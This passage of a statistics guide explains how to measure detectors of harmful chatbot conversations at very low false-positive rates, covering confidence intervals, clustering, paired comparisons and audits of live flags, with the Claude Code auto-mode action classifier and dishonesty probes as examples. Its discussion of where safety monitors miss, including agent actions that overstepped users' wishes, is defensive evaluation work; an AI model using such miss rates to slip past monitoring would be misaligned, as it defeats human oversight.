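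The increases were concentrated in the first nine tests, mostly on updates that turned a base model into an instruction-following one. The rate doubled in only two of nine updates to models closer to what a service would run. Shire and Kim warn that the two groups also differed in prompt format, so the type of update may not explain the difference.

The repair takes little work if the operator has kept the calibration pool. Shire and Kim ran the stored harmless prompts through the new model and reset the threshold from the new scores. In the first nine tests, this brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target, without any new labels. They used 1,000 prompts for a 1% target, but a service with a 0.01% target would have to store tens of thousands.

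The operator can use stored prompts to reset the threshold for a new model, but not for new traffic. If the service opens to business customers, adds a language or starts accepting longer documents, the operator needs a fresh sample of harmless cases that includes the new traffic. Even without an obvious change, it makes sense to calibrate on one month's traffic and test on the next month's, so that the gap between the nominal and realized rates includes the effect of ordinary drift.

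A new threshold also can't separate scores that overlap. Schwarz took the probes that had flagged most of the legitimate requests in the same-topic pairs, chose a new threshold for each probe using some of the pairs, and tested it on the others. The average of the miss rate and the false-positive rate was still between 23% and 33%. If a new threshold brings the false-positive rate back within budget but recall falls sharply, the detector needs retraining.

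## How many cases are needed and which intervals to give

Even with 1,000 negatives, a single score determines the threshold for a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so a slightly different sample of harmless conversations could have given a quite different threshold. The accuracy of a measured false-positive rate depends on the number of false alarms, however many negatives were tested.

If false alarms are independent, a count that averages k has a standard deviation of about √k. The 95% margin of error, as a share of the count, is about 1.96/√k, or 62% with 10 false alarms, 20% with 100 and 10% with 400. At a false alarm rate of 0.01%, a test set needs about a million negatives to produce 100 false alarms.

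### When the test finds no false alarms

Suppose a detector raises no false alarms on n negatives. If its true false-positive rate were F, the chance of this would be (1 − F)^n. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − F)^n = 0.05, so F = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the same limit for early drug trials in which no patient has a given side effect. Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. To show that a rate is below 0.01%, an evaluator therefore needs about 30,000 negatives with no false alarms. The same equation gives the size of the smallest calibration pool that can support a threshold with a guarantee.

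The negatives have to be free of harmful conversations, because 30,000 unlabeled conversations in the running example would include about three, and a good detector would flag most of them.

Even on clean negatives, a good detector can easily fail this test. If its true false-alarm rate is 0.005%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of producing no false alarms on 30,000 negatives. With 200,000 negatives, the evaluator can allow up to 12 false alarms and still conclude that the rate is below 0.01%, so the same detector passes 79% of the time.

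The limit of 3/n depends only on the size of the test, so even an excellent detector gets an upper limit of 1% when tested on only 300 negatives. The same problem occurs in drug safety. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, applying the 3/n rule to side effects that never occurred in a trial can make them seem more common than they are.

### Exact and Wilson intervals

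A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true rate in 95% of repeated tests. The share of tests in which it really does so is the method's coverage. For a measured proportion p on n cases, most textbooks give the Wald interval:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The Wald interval assumes that the estimate is normally distributed, with a standard deviation that can be calculated from the estimate itself. Both assumptions fail when counts are near zero. With no false alarms, the interval has zero width, which would mean the rate is known to be exactly zero. With one, two or three false alarms, the lower limit is negative.

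Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, show how erratic the coverage is. For a true rate of 0.5%, it climbs to 94.5% at 591 cases and drops to 79.2% at 592. When a test finds exactly one event, the interval's upper limit is about 2.958 events. The true rate corresponds to 2.955 events with 591 cases, just inside the interval, and to 2.960 with 592, just outside. About 15% of tests find exactly one event, and at 592 cases all of their intervals miss the true rate.

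The Clopper-Pearson interval, often called exact, avoids the normal distribution. If the detector flags k of n negatives, the two limits are:

- the rate at which k or more false alarms would have a chance of 2.5%;
- the rate at which k or fewer would have a chance of 2.5%.

Statistical software computes the lower limit as the 2.5% point of a beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1, and the upper limit as the 97.5% point of one with parameters k + 1 and n − k. The coverage is never below 95% and often above it, so the interval is somewhat wider than necessary. With no false alarms, the upper limit is about 3.7/n, compared with 3/n from the rule of three, because this interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, while the rule of three allows the full 5% at the upper end.

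The Wilson interval keeps the normal approximation but uses the spread that each candidate rate would produce, instead of the spread at the estimate. It contains every rate F for which p lies within 1.96 × √(F(1 − F)/n) of F. Solving that condition for F, with z = 1.96, gives

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

These are the three intervals for a test with 50,000 negatives:

| False alarms | Wald | Wilson | Exact |
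|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0.0077% | 0% to 0.0074% |
| 1 | below 0% to 0.0059% | 0.0004% to 0.0113% | 0.00005% to 0.0111% |
| 5 | 0.0012% to 0.0188% | 0.0043% to 0.0234% | 0.0032% to 0.0233% |
| 50 | 0.072% to 0.128% | 0.076% to 0.132% | 0.074% to 0.132% |

Even with 50 false alarms, the Wald interval is slightly too low. The Wilson and exact intervals have almost the same upper limit, which matters most to an operator with a budget, so either will do. The exact interval is safer for a promise to customers.

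For more than 40 cases, Brown and colleagues recommend the simpler Agresti-Coull interval. At 95% confidence, it is roughly the Wald interval after adding two successes and two failures to the data. It is less suitable for rare events because its lower end is still negative with zero or one false alarm.

### From counts to a range for precision

Suppose the running example's detector catches 80 of 100 harmful test conversations and flags 5 of 50,000 harmless ones, at a threshold that the evaluator fixed beforehand. The exact intervals are:

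- recall: 80%, with an interval of 71% to 87%;
- false-positive rate: 0.01%, with an interval of 0.003% to 0.023%.

At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, Bayes' rule gives a precision of 44%. Precision falls to 23% if we take the low end of the interval for recall (71%) and the high end for the false-positive rate (0.023%). It rises to 73% at the opposite ends (87% and 0.003%). The service's reviewers might therefore find that anywhere from about a quarter to nearly three quarters of their flags are right.

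Combining the ends in this way is conservative. Precision would be as low as 23% only if the true recall were at the bottom of its interval and the true false-positive rate were at the top of its interval. The two estimates come from different conversations, so their errors are independent and are unlikely to both be that large in the unfavorable direction. An evaluator can account for this by computing the two margins on a log scale and taking the square root of the sum of their squares. The resulting interval for precision is 25% to 71%, which is only a little narrower because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the five false alarms.

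Brabec and colleagues point out that two independent 95% intervals both contain the true values with a probability of only 0.95², or about 90%, so the combined range for precision has a guaranteed coverage of only 90%. The actual coverage is usually higher, because precision can stay within its range when one of the rates is outside its interval. For example, a true recall of 90% would be outside its interval, but precision would be 47%, which is still within its range. Using 97.5% intervals for both rates raises the guaranteed coverage to 95%.

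More positives would barely narrow the range for precision here. With 800 of 1,000 harmful conversations caught, the range would be 25% to 72%. With 100 positives but 500,000 negatives and 50 false alarms, it would be 35% to 54%.

All these ranges take the prevalence as known. If it were 1 in 20,000, the original test would give a range of 13% to 57%.

### Why relative errors matter

The formula for precision shows why five false alarms cause so much trouble. Dividing the top and bottom of Bayes' rule by πR leaves the two rates only as a ratio:

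precision = 1 / (1 + xF/R), where x = (1 − π)/π

If a detector's false-positive rate is estimated at 0.01% but is really 0.02%, the error is only 0.01 percentage points, yet the odds that a flag is right are half what the estimate implies.

Brabec and colleagues turned this into a theorem. Let a be the margin of error of the false-positive rate divided by the rate itself, and b the same for recall. Then, whatever the prevalence, the range of possible precisions is no wider than the larger of a and b. The proof takes four steps:

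1. The ratio F/R is smallest at r₁ = F(1 − a) / (R(1 + b)) and largest at r₂ = F(1 + a) / (R(1 − b)).
2. The width of the range for precision is 1/(1 + xr₁) − 1/(1 + xr₂). It shrinks to zero when positives are either very common or very rare, and setting its derivative to zero shows that it peaks at x = 1/√(r₁r₂).
3. At the peak, the width is Δ = (1 − s)/(1 + s), where s² = r₁/r₂ = (1 − a)(1 − b) / ((1 + a)(1 + b)).
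4. If a and b both equal c, then s = (1 − c)/(1 + c) and Δ = c. Reducing either error makes s larger and Δ smaller, so Δ can never exceed the larger of the two.

In their example, a detector has a recall of 60% ± 6 percentage points and a false-positive rate of 0.1% ± 0.01 points. Both relative errors are 10%, so the range for precision is at most 10 points wide. If the margin on the false-positive rate grows to 0.05 points, that rate's relative error rises to 50% and the bound to 50 points. The exact formula in step 3 gives a maximum width of only 31 points, at a prevalence of about 1 in 700.

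The theorem assumes symmetric intervals with margins smaller than the estimates. It does not cover the test with five false alarms, because the upper limit of 0.023% is 133% above the estimate. The theorem is more useful for planning a test, since an evaluator who already has data and a known prevalence is better off calculating the range directly.

Suppose an evaluator wants a range at most 20 points wide at every prevalence, for a detector with about 80% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.01%. The simple bound requires the relative errors of recall and the false-positive rate to be 20% or less each, which takes about 24 positives and nearly a million negatives. With 100 positives, the relative error of recall falls to about 10%, and the exact formula then allows a relative error of 30% for the false-positive rate. That requires about 44 false alarms, which means about 440,000 negatives.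 Adding 76 positives therefore reduces the number of negatives needed by more than half a million.

### Sample sizes from malware testing

In *Improving Zero-Day Malware Testing Methodology Using Statistically Significant Time-Lagged Test Samples*, Berlin and Saxe (2016) calculated how many files a test of antivirus software needs for the measured rate to be close to the true one with 95% probability. They treated each file as the toss of a weighted coin. For false-positive rates of 0.001% to 0.1%, they concluded that a test needs about a million harmless files to get within 50% of the true rate. For recall, they found that it needs about 10,000 malware files to get within 1% of the true value.

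The million applies to the strict end of their range. The normal approximation is good enough for a rough plan and gives these numbers of negatives:

| True false-positive rate | Within 50% | Within 20% | Within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 15,000 | 96,000 | 384,000 |
| 0.01% | 154,000 | 960,000 | 3.8 million |
| 0.001% | 1.5 million | 9.6 million | 38 million |

If the aim is to estimate precision, estimating recall to within 1% is wasted effort when the false-positive rate may be off by 50%. At 80% recall, fewer than 100 positives are enough to estimate recall to within 10%.

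Berlin and Saxe also show that small tests tend to make a detector look better than it is. The measured false-positive rate is correct on average, but its distribution is skewed. If the true rate is 0.01% and the test has 10,000 negatives, the expected number of false alarms is one, but the chance of seeing none is 37% and the chance of seeing two or more is 26%. Occasional very bad results offset the more common results that are too good. Reporting only the best of several small tests also makes a detector look too good.

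They checked this on their own malware detector. At low false-positive rates, its ROC curve looked better on a smaller set of files than on a set of 1.3 million. One pair of curves is weak evidence, since the two sets may have differed in content, but the argument from the binomial distribution does not depend on this comparison.

### Uncertainty in the threshold

The intervals so far assume a fixed threshold. This is right for an operator who has frozen the threshold and wants to know how it performs. A paper's claim of 80% recall "at a false-positive rate of 0.01%" is broader, because a different calibration pool would have led to a different threshold.

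If a threshold is set so that ten of 100,000 calibration negatives score above it, the true false-positive rate will be between 0.0055% and 0.018% in 95% of cases. On the running example's curve, recall is about 75% at the lower rate and 82% at the higher one. So the choice of calibration negatives can change recall by about as much as the choice of 1,000 test positives does.

The problem is worse at lower false-positive rates. In a study of membership inference, Jebreel and colleagues found that thresholds varied substantially more between training runs at a false-positive rate of 0.001% than at 0.1%. They calculated precision from the false-positive rate each threshold actually achieved, because the nominal rate would have been misleading.

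A bootstrap can include this uncertainty. It imitates new samples by drawing cases at random from the existing ones, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all:

1. Draw a new calibration pool of the same size from the old one, and reset the threshold by the original rule (the 11th-highest score, say).
2. Draw new test negatives from the test negatives, and new positives from the positives.
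3. Apply the new threshold, and record recall, the false-positive rate and precision at the expected prevalence.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of each metric are the ends of its interval.

Evaluators who leave out the first step get intervals that are too narrow for the broader claim. *A smooth ROC curve estimator based on log-concave density estimates* (2011) describes a bootstrap by Zhou and Qin that allows for the estimated threshold. In their simulations it had better coverage than the alternatives and shorter intervals, though it did poorly with small samples when recall was above 95%. Similarly, *Semiparametric Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis in the Presence of an Imperfect Reference* (2026), which fits a smooth ROC curve with an adjustable parameter, found that coverage could be much too low if the parameter was held fixed instead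 of estimated again in each redraw.

Software packages offer several ways to turn the redraws into an interval. One is the "basic" bootstrap, which mirrors the percentiles around the original estimate. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) found that this method almost always had worse coverage than plain percentiles or a version that corrects for bias and skew.

No version of the bootstrap works well when there are only a handful of false alarms. If the test set has none, every resample also has none, and the interval runs from zero to zero. With 5 false alarms in 50,000 negatives, the percentile interval is 0.002% to 0.020%, and both ends are below those of the exact interval. It makes sense to use the exact or Wilson interval for the false-positive rate and keep the bootstrap for recall and for comparisons between detectors.

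### When cases come in clusters

All the formulas above assume independent cases, but false alarms tend to cluster. Suppose the 50,000 harmless conversations come from 5,000 users, and one of them, a network engineer, triggered all five false alarms. The sample then includes only one such user, and a new sample might include none or three.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors for tests of language models, and *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) restates the formula. With s = 1 for a flagged case, s = 0 for any other and s̄ for the average,

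clustered SE² = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

where SE is the ordinary standard error and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different cases in the same cluster. Five independent false alarms contribute 5/n² to the variance. If all of them belong to one user, they form 20 ordered pairs and add another 20/n². The standard error rises from 2.2 false alarms to 5.

Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, use such a variance to work out an effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would give the same uncertainty:

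effective n = p(1 − p) / clustered SE²

For the engineer's service, the effective number of cases is 10,000 instead of 50,000. With this number, the Wilson interval is 0.002% to 0.057%, while the upper limit without the adjustment was 0.023%. If there are no false alarms, the formula for the effective number gives zero divided by zero. The cautious choice is then to count each user as one case.

Fogliato and colleagues studied face recognition, where the same photograph appears in many comparisons. In simulations with 50 people and five photographs of each, only the adjusted Wilson interval kept its coverage near 95% in every condition. The unadjusted Wilson interval was too narrow in some conditions, and the bootstrap intervals were too narrow when error rates were close to zero.

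The remedy for a bootstrap is to redraw whole users, with all their conversations, instead of single conversations. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, similarly keeps repeated answers to one question, or questions about one passage, together when it redraws. In the engineer's case, redrawing users gives an interval of 0% to 0.03%. This is wider than before, but the upper limit is still too low, as expected from the simulations by Fogliato and colleagues.

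Positives form clusters too. For example, the jailbreak prompts in Google DeepMind's probe tests are variations on a much smaller set of requests, so an evaluator should resample the original requests rather than the individual prompts. Evaluators often seem to ignore such clustering. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small. Correcting them would make the intervals 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

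### Comparing two detectors on the same cases

Suppose detector A catches 80 of 100 harmful conversations and detector B catches 86 of the same 100. Their exact intervals are 71% to 87% and 78% to 92%. The large overlap does not settle whether B is better, because most of the uncertainty is about which harmful conversations happened to be in the test, and both detectors were tested on the same ones.

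The useful evidence is in the conversations that only one of them caught. If the detectors were equally good, each such conversation would be as likely to favor A as B, like the toss of a coin. The same six-point lead can then mean different things:

| Caught only by B | Caught only by A | Chance of a split at least this uneven between equal detectors |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 3% |
| 8 | 2 | 11% |

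This calculation is the exact McNemar test. For an interval, the evaluator can compute the standard error of the difference in recall by taking the difference between the two results on each conversation (1, 0 or −1) and dividing the standard deviation of those differences by √n. In the second row this standard error is 3.1 points, whereas treating the two recalls as independent would give 5.3.

A report should therefore give both counts. *An Exploratory Pilot Analysis of Paired PD-L1 and Siglec-15 SPR Sensorgrams* (2026) does this for a cancer test that combines two markers. At each limit on false positives, it lists the cancers that only the combination detects and those that only the single marker detects. The limits are zero, one and two false positives among ten healthy patients, so each step raises the allowed false positive rate by ten percentage points. The paper presents its results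 as descriptive.

The coin-toss calculation treats both thresholds as fixed. To include their uncertainty, the evaluator can bootstrap the difference in recall. Each resample has to use the same calibration negatives and the same positives for both detectors, and reset both thresholds to meet the same budget. Resampling separately for each detector would lose the advantage of the paired test.

With many detectors, some pairs will seem to differ by chance. Ten detectors make 45 pairs, and about two of those would differ significantly at the 5% level even if all ten detectors were equally good. *evalci* corrects for comparisons between all pairs, including those a researcher might not have planned to mention.

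### Pooled scores in membership inference

In membership inference, negatives are especially scarce when measuring how exposed a single training example is, because the only negatives are the models trained without that example. With 64 models, half of them trained without the example, there are 32 negatives, too few to estimate a false-positive rate of 1%. With 4,096 models there are about 2,000 negatives, and around 20 of them lie above the threshold for a 1% rate.

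Most researchers cannot train thousands of models, so they usually pool the scores of many examples and set one threshold for all of them. In *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) proved that the pooled false-positive rate and recall are the averages of the individual examples' rates. A pooled false-positive rate of 1% can therefore hide rates far above 1% for some examples and near zero for others.

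At a false-positive rate of 1%, the LiRA attack's pooled recall was higher than its average recall when each example had its own threshold set to give that rate. This is expected, because a single threshold on LiRA's likelihood ratio lets most of the false positives fall on the examples where they add the most recall. The pooled figure is correct for an attacker who uses one threshold for all examples, but it overstates how exposed the examples are on average if each has a false-positive rate of 1%.

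This correction needs no extra training. For each example, Jälkö and colleagues subtract the average score of the models trained without it and divide by the standard deviation of those scores. They also flip the sign where members tend to score lower. If the scores are normally distributed, one threshold then gives every example the same false-positive rate. With this change, 64 models came close to the reference value from 4,096 models. The tests used a false-positive rate of 1%. Assuming normal scores is riskier at 0.001%, where the result depends on the far tail of the distribution.

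They also found a bias that affects the scores before any pooling. Researchers usually draw every training set from one fixed collection, often taking half of it each time. The training sets overlap, so the models differ less than models trained on fresh data would. For a statistic of a sample of N cases from a collection of N₊, the variance shrinks by a factor of about

f = 1 − N/N₊

With half the collection, f is 0.5, and the distance between members' and non-members' scores, measured in standard deviations, appears to be 1.4 times its true value. An example with a true AUROC of 0.70 would seem to have one of 0.77.

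Jälkö and colleagues tested 100 examples each from a set of income records and a set of tissue images. The measured AUROC exceeded the true one by a wider margin when the training sets took up a larger share of the collection. Dividing the variance by f corrected most of this error for the images but overcorrected for the income records, because some of the variation between models does not depend on which data they were trained on. Measuring the variance at two different shares separates this variation from the variation caused by the training data. This gave better results but requires training more models.

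Even a correct average can mislead someone who cares about the worst case. Jälkö and colleagues cite a study by Aerni and colleagues in which recall at a false-positive rate of 0.1% averaged 4% but reached 99.9% for one example.

### Recall at 1% on a small balanced test

In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) tested whether a probe can learn to detect rare misbehavior from very few examples of it. They trained probes to recognize spam in the Enron-Spam emails and dishonest answers in MASK, a benchmark that pressures language models to lie. They trained one set of probes on equal numbers of positives and negatives, and another on the same few positives but many more negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for MASK).

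Extra negatives brought these average gains for the five probes with the highest AUROC:

| Positives in training | Task | Gain in AUROC | Gain in recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Spam | 0.045 | 9.3 points |
| 1 to 10 | Dishonesty | 0.055 | 3.4 points |
| 50 to 150 | Spam | 0.000 | 1.5 points |
| 50 to 150 | Dishonesty | 0.007 | 4.1 points |

The test sets were half positive and half negative, but the paper does not give their sizes, so a reader cannot tell how many negatives were used to set the threshold. The figures of 1,750 and 340 are counts of training cases. With 100 test negatives, a false-positive rate of 1% allows one false alarm. If the MASK test set had 340 negatives, the same rate would allow three, and the true false-positive rate at that threshold could be from 0.3% to 2.6%.

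Tyagi and Heimersheim averaged over ten random reshufflings of the data, which removes some of the noise. But the reshufflings draw on the same limited set of cases, so they are not ten independent tests. The 9.3-point gain for spam is probably real, since AUROC also rose. The smaller gains in recall are harder to trust without intervals. For dishonesty, recall improved slightly more with 50 to 150 positives than with 1 to 10, although the AUROC gain had almost vanished. A noisy threshold could easily produce that pattern.

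They balanced the test sets so that the imbalance in training would not skew the metrics. But neither metric depends on the ratio of positives to negatives, so balancing had no benefit, and it limited the number of negatives to the number of positives. Testing on 5,000 harmless emails would have put 50 above the threshold and cut the margin of error on the false-positive rate to about 28% of that rate.

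## Reporting the result and checking it on live traffic

An operator considering somebody else's detector needs to work out what it would do on their own traffic. That takes about a dozen facts from the evaluation, and evaluators often leave some out. Once the detector is running, the operator can check a few of these facts within days. The number of misses is much harder to check and may stay uncertain for as long as the service runs.

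### What to report

| The evaluator should give | Because |
|---|---|
| The unit of decision | A detector that flags 0.1% of harmless messages may flag 5% of harmless conversations |
| The source and number of positives | The number limits the accuracy of recall, which holds only for attacks like these |
| The source and number of negatives | The number limits how low a false-positive rate the test can confirm, and harmless traffic elsewhere may score higher |
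| The rule and the data behind the threshold | Nobody can deploy a threshold that depends on the test's answers |
| The nominal and realized false-positive rates | The gap shows how well the threshold carried over to new cases |
| Recall, with an interval | 8 of 10 and 800 of 1,000 are both 80% |
| Recall for each type of positive | Attackers will move to the type that the detector misses |
| Results at a stricter and a looser rate | Most budgets are uncertain, and other operators have different ones |
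| A ROC curve with a logarithmic horizontal axis | Readers can look up recall at a budget that the evaluator did not consider |
| Expected flags per day | The operator can compare them with the number of reviewers |
| Precision over a range of prevalences | Nobody knows the live prevalence exactly, and it changes |

The counts should include the number of independent sources, such as users or original prompts. Maier-Hein and colleagues write that a common flaw in applying metrics is to ignore nested data, such as several images from one patient.

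Recall works better than F1 for the breakdown by type because F1 changes with the share of positives. *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (2026), a benchmark for deciding whether two company names belong to the same group, has several types of test pairs. Positives make up 97.3% of one type and 10.2% of another. A program that answered yes to every pair would have an F1 of 98.6% on the first type and 18.5% on the second, even though it doesn't distinguish positives from negatives in either.

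The expected number of flags depends on traffic, so a developer who supplies many services could report false alarms per million cases instead. *STRAL* (2026), a study of detectors that keep learning from security analysts' labels, reports this rate. On one dataset, its six methods ranged from 30% recall with 2,661 false alarms per million events to 70% recall with 10,081. The study also counts the detections each update gains and loses. The main method found 3,000 attacks that the original detector had missed but missed 2,328 that the original had caught, a loss that the rise in overall recall would have hidden.

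A ROC curve should carry a warning that its left end is based on very few false alarms. With 100,000 test negatives, one false alarm is a rate of 0.001%, so each of the first few steps in the curve depends on one conversation. The evaluator can mark the 0.01% point, where the count reaches ten false alarms, and ask readers to treat the curve to the left of it as a rough estimate.

### A complete report for the running example

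Suppose the developer of the chatbot detector has 1,000 harmful conversations and 200,000 harmless ones, calibrates on one month's traffic, and tests on the next month's. A full report fits on a page. Its figures are invented, and its 95% intervals are exact.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Use | Flags go to human reviewers, who can read 500 a day |
| Unit | A whole conversation |
| Positives | 1,000 conversations that security experts wrote, each from a different prompt |
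| Negatives | Random live conversations, one per user: 100,000 from September and 100,000 from October. Reviewers who could not see the scores read the 150 highest-scoring in each month and removed 17 harmful ones before the final count |
| Threshold | The 11th-highest score in the September pool. The detector flags only higher scores |
| False-positive rate | Nominal 0.01%. Realized in October 0.014% (14 of 100,000), interval 0.008% to 0.023% |
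| Recall | 81% (810 of 1,000), interval 78% to 83% |
| Recall on direct requests | 88% (440 of 500), interval 85% to 91% |
| Recall on requests spread over several messages | 77% (230 of 300), interval 71% to 81% |
| Recall on requests disguised as fiction | 70% (140 of 200), interval 63% to 76% |
| Expected flags per day, for 1,000,000 conversations with 100 harmful | 221, of which 81 are true and 140 false (77 to 235 false) |
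| Precision if 1 conversation in 1,000 is harmful | 85%, range 77% to 92% |
| Precision if 1 in 10,000 is harmful | 37%, range 25% to 52% |
| Precision if 1 in 100,000 is harmful | 5%, range 3% to 10% |
| ROC curve | Attached, with a logarithmic horizontal axis from 0.001% to 100% |
| Not tested | Languages other than English, and attackers who adapt to the detector |

The results at nearby rates need a small table of their own:

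| Nominal rate | Realized rate | Recall | Flags per day | Precision at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.002% (2 false alarms) | 61% | 81 | 75% |
| 0.01% | 0.014% (14) | 81% | 221 | 37% |
| 0.1% | 0.096% (96) | 88% | 1,048 | 8% |

The operator's review capacity allows a false-positive rate of about 0.042%, well above even the upper end of the interval, 0.023%. The detector may not meet a target of 50% precision, since the best estimate is 37% and the range only just reaches 52%. An operator who wanted the 0.001% threshold should ask for a larger test, because two false alarms are consistent with any true rate from 0.0002% to 0.007%.

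The report's main weakness is that experts wrote all the positives and the developer chose the proportions of the three types. If real attackers mostly used fiction, recall would be closer to 70% than to 81%.

### Auditing "AUROC 0.98"

If a paper reports only that its detector has an AUROC of 0.98, the reader can conclude little more than that a random positive outscores a random negative 98% of the time. The ROC curve could stay at zero recall up to a false-positive rate of 2% and then jump to 100%, or it could jump to 98% recall immediately and stay flat almost to the end. Both curves have an area of 0.98, so recall at a false-positive rate of 0.01% could be anything from 0% to 98%.

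Real curves are smoother, but that doesn't narrow the range much. Suppose that negatives' scores follow a standard normal distribution and positives' scores follow another normal distribution, placed so that AUROC is 0.98. Recall then depends on how widely the positives' scores spread:

| Standard deviation of positives' scores | Recall at 1% FPR | Recall at 0.1% | Recall at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
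| 0.5 | 48% | 6% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 72% | 43% | 21% |
| 2 | 87% | 77% | 67% |

On the chatbot service, the top-row detector would catch about one harmful conversation every five days at the 0.01% budget, while the bottom-row detector would catch 67 a day.

The competition on early esophageal cancer shows how misleading AUROC can be. Jaspers and colleagues report that the winning entry had an AUROC of 0.920, but its precision was 3.5% at 90% recall and a ratio of 100 normal images to one with early cancer. Precision of 3.5% means about 27.6 false flags for each true one. Dividing that by 100 and multiplying by the 90% recall gives a false-positive rate of about 25%. Jaspers and colleagues conclude that evaluators should treat precision at the required recall, with its uncertainty, as an essential part of any result.

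Readers should ask for recall at the operator's maximum acceptable false-positive rate, and for the number of negatives used to measure that rate. A test with 1,000 negatives can't establish recall at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, because a single false positive already makes the rate 0.1%.

### Auditing "95% recall at 1% FPR"

This claim is better because the operator can multiply its rates by the service's traffic to get daily counts. The chatbot service would get 95 true flags and 9,999 false alarms a day, so precision would be 0.9% and the queue would be twenty times what the reviewers can handle. The operator would have to raise the threshold, and could conclude only that recall at a 0.01% false positive rate is at most 95%.

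Even the 1% false positive rate needs checking. If it is a rate per message and errors are independent, the detector would flag about 40% of harmless 50-message conversations. If it comes from one false alarm among 100 negatives, the true rate could be as high as 5.4%, or 54,000 false alarms a day. A recall of 95% could come from 19 of 20 positives, with a confidence interval of 75% to 99.9%, or from 950 of 1,000, with an interval of 93% to 96%.

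Here the operator should ask for recall at a 0.01% false positive rate, with the threshold set on separate negatives. If the evaluator has never calculated it, the operator should ask for the raw test scores and labels instead, because a reader can compute nearly everything else from them.

Some published results sit between a thin claim and a full report. Anthropic built "auto mode" for Claude Code, its programming agent, in which a classifier checks the agent's actions instead of asking the user to approve them. (Users had been approving 93% of the requests anyway.) A summary by gu-log (2026) gives these test results for the two-stage system:

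| Test cases | First stage | Whole system |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions | 8.5% false positives | 0.4% false positives |
| 52 real actions that overstepped the user's wishes | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

The case counts let readers judge how precise the percentages are. The 0.4% corresponds to 40 false alarms, so the interval is about 0.3% to 0.5%. The 17% corresponds to 9 of 52 cases, so the true share of misses could be anywhere from 8% to 30%. No whole number of cases out of 52 gives 6.6%. That figure may be an average over several runs, so it is worth asking how it was calculated.

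The 0.4% false-block rate is per action, so a session of 200 actions has a 55% chance of at least one false block if errors are independent. That may be acceptable, because Claude usually finds a safer way to proceed after a block, or asks the user, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The share of real actions that are dangerous is missing, and nobody can calculate precision without it.

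### What the flags show

Reviewers can measure a live detector's precision from the flags they already read. In the running example, they read 180 flags a day and 80 are correct, so after one day the precision estimate is 44%, with an interval of 37% to 52%. After a week, the interval narrows to 42% to 47%. If there are too many flags to read, reviewers should estimate precision from a random sample, because the highest-scoring flags are correct more often than the rest and would overstate it.

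The operator can also use the flags to estimate the false-positive rate very accurately. Almost all traffic is harmless, so the rate is roughly the number of false alarms divided by the total number of conversations. A week brings about 700 false alarms in seven million conversations, which puts the margin of error at about 7% of the rate. Few evaluators could build a test set that large.

But counting true flags measures only the product of prevalence and recall. Eighty true flags a day could mean that 100 conversations are harmful and the detector catches 80% of them, or that 1,000 are harmful and it catches 8%. Similarly, a drop in true flags could mean that attackers have left or that they have found a way around the detector.

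### Why a random search for misses fails

To look for misses, reviewers have to read unflagged conversations. Suppose they read 3,000 at random. Only about 20 of the 999,820 unflagged conversations in a day are harmful, so there is a 94% chance that the sample contains none. In that case, by the rule of three, up to 0.1% of unflagged conversations could be harmful, which is about 1,000 misses a day. With 80 true flags, recall could be as low as 80/1,080, or 7%.

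A clean sample of about 37,500 would rule out recall below 50%. But a detector that misses 20 events a day would have less than an even chance of producing a clean sample of that size.

In *Needle in a Haystack* (2020), Marchant and Rubinstein show where the trouble comes from. If reviewers label N random cases, the variance of the estimated recall is approximately

R(1 − R) / (πN)

where R is recall and π is prevalence. The variance of estimated accuracy has no π in it, so random sampling measures accuracy well and recall terribly. To estimate 80% recall to within ten percentage points at a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, reviewers would have to label about 615,000 conversations.

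### Sampling by score

Most missed conversations probably score just below the threshold, so it makes sense to read more of those. The reviewers then have to correct for having favored them. If pᵢ is the chance that conversation i enters the sample, the estimate is

estimated misses = sum of 1/pᵢ over the harmful conversations found

A harmful conversation with a one in ten chance of selection counts as ten if selected and zero otherwise, so on average it counts as one. The same is true of every other miss, so the estimate is right on average, however poor the scores are, as long as every unflagged conversation has some chance of selection.

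The table applies this to the running example, using the example's five operating points as the boundaries between score bands. The reviewers again read 3,000 conversations. They can read 320 a day on top of the flagged ones, so this takes between nine and ten days.

| Score band | Conversations per day | Harmful among them | Number read | Expected finds | Misses per day that each find represents |
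|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between the 0.01% and 0.1% thresholds | 908 | 8 | 500 | 4.4 | 1.8 |
| Between the 0.1% and 1% thresholds | 9,004 | 5 | 500 | 0.28 | 18 |
| Between the 1% and 10% thresholds | 89,996 | 5 | 1,000 | 0.06 | 90 |
| Below the 10% threshold | 899,912 | 2 | 1,000 | 0.002 | 900 |

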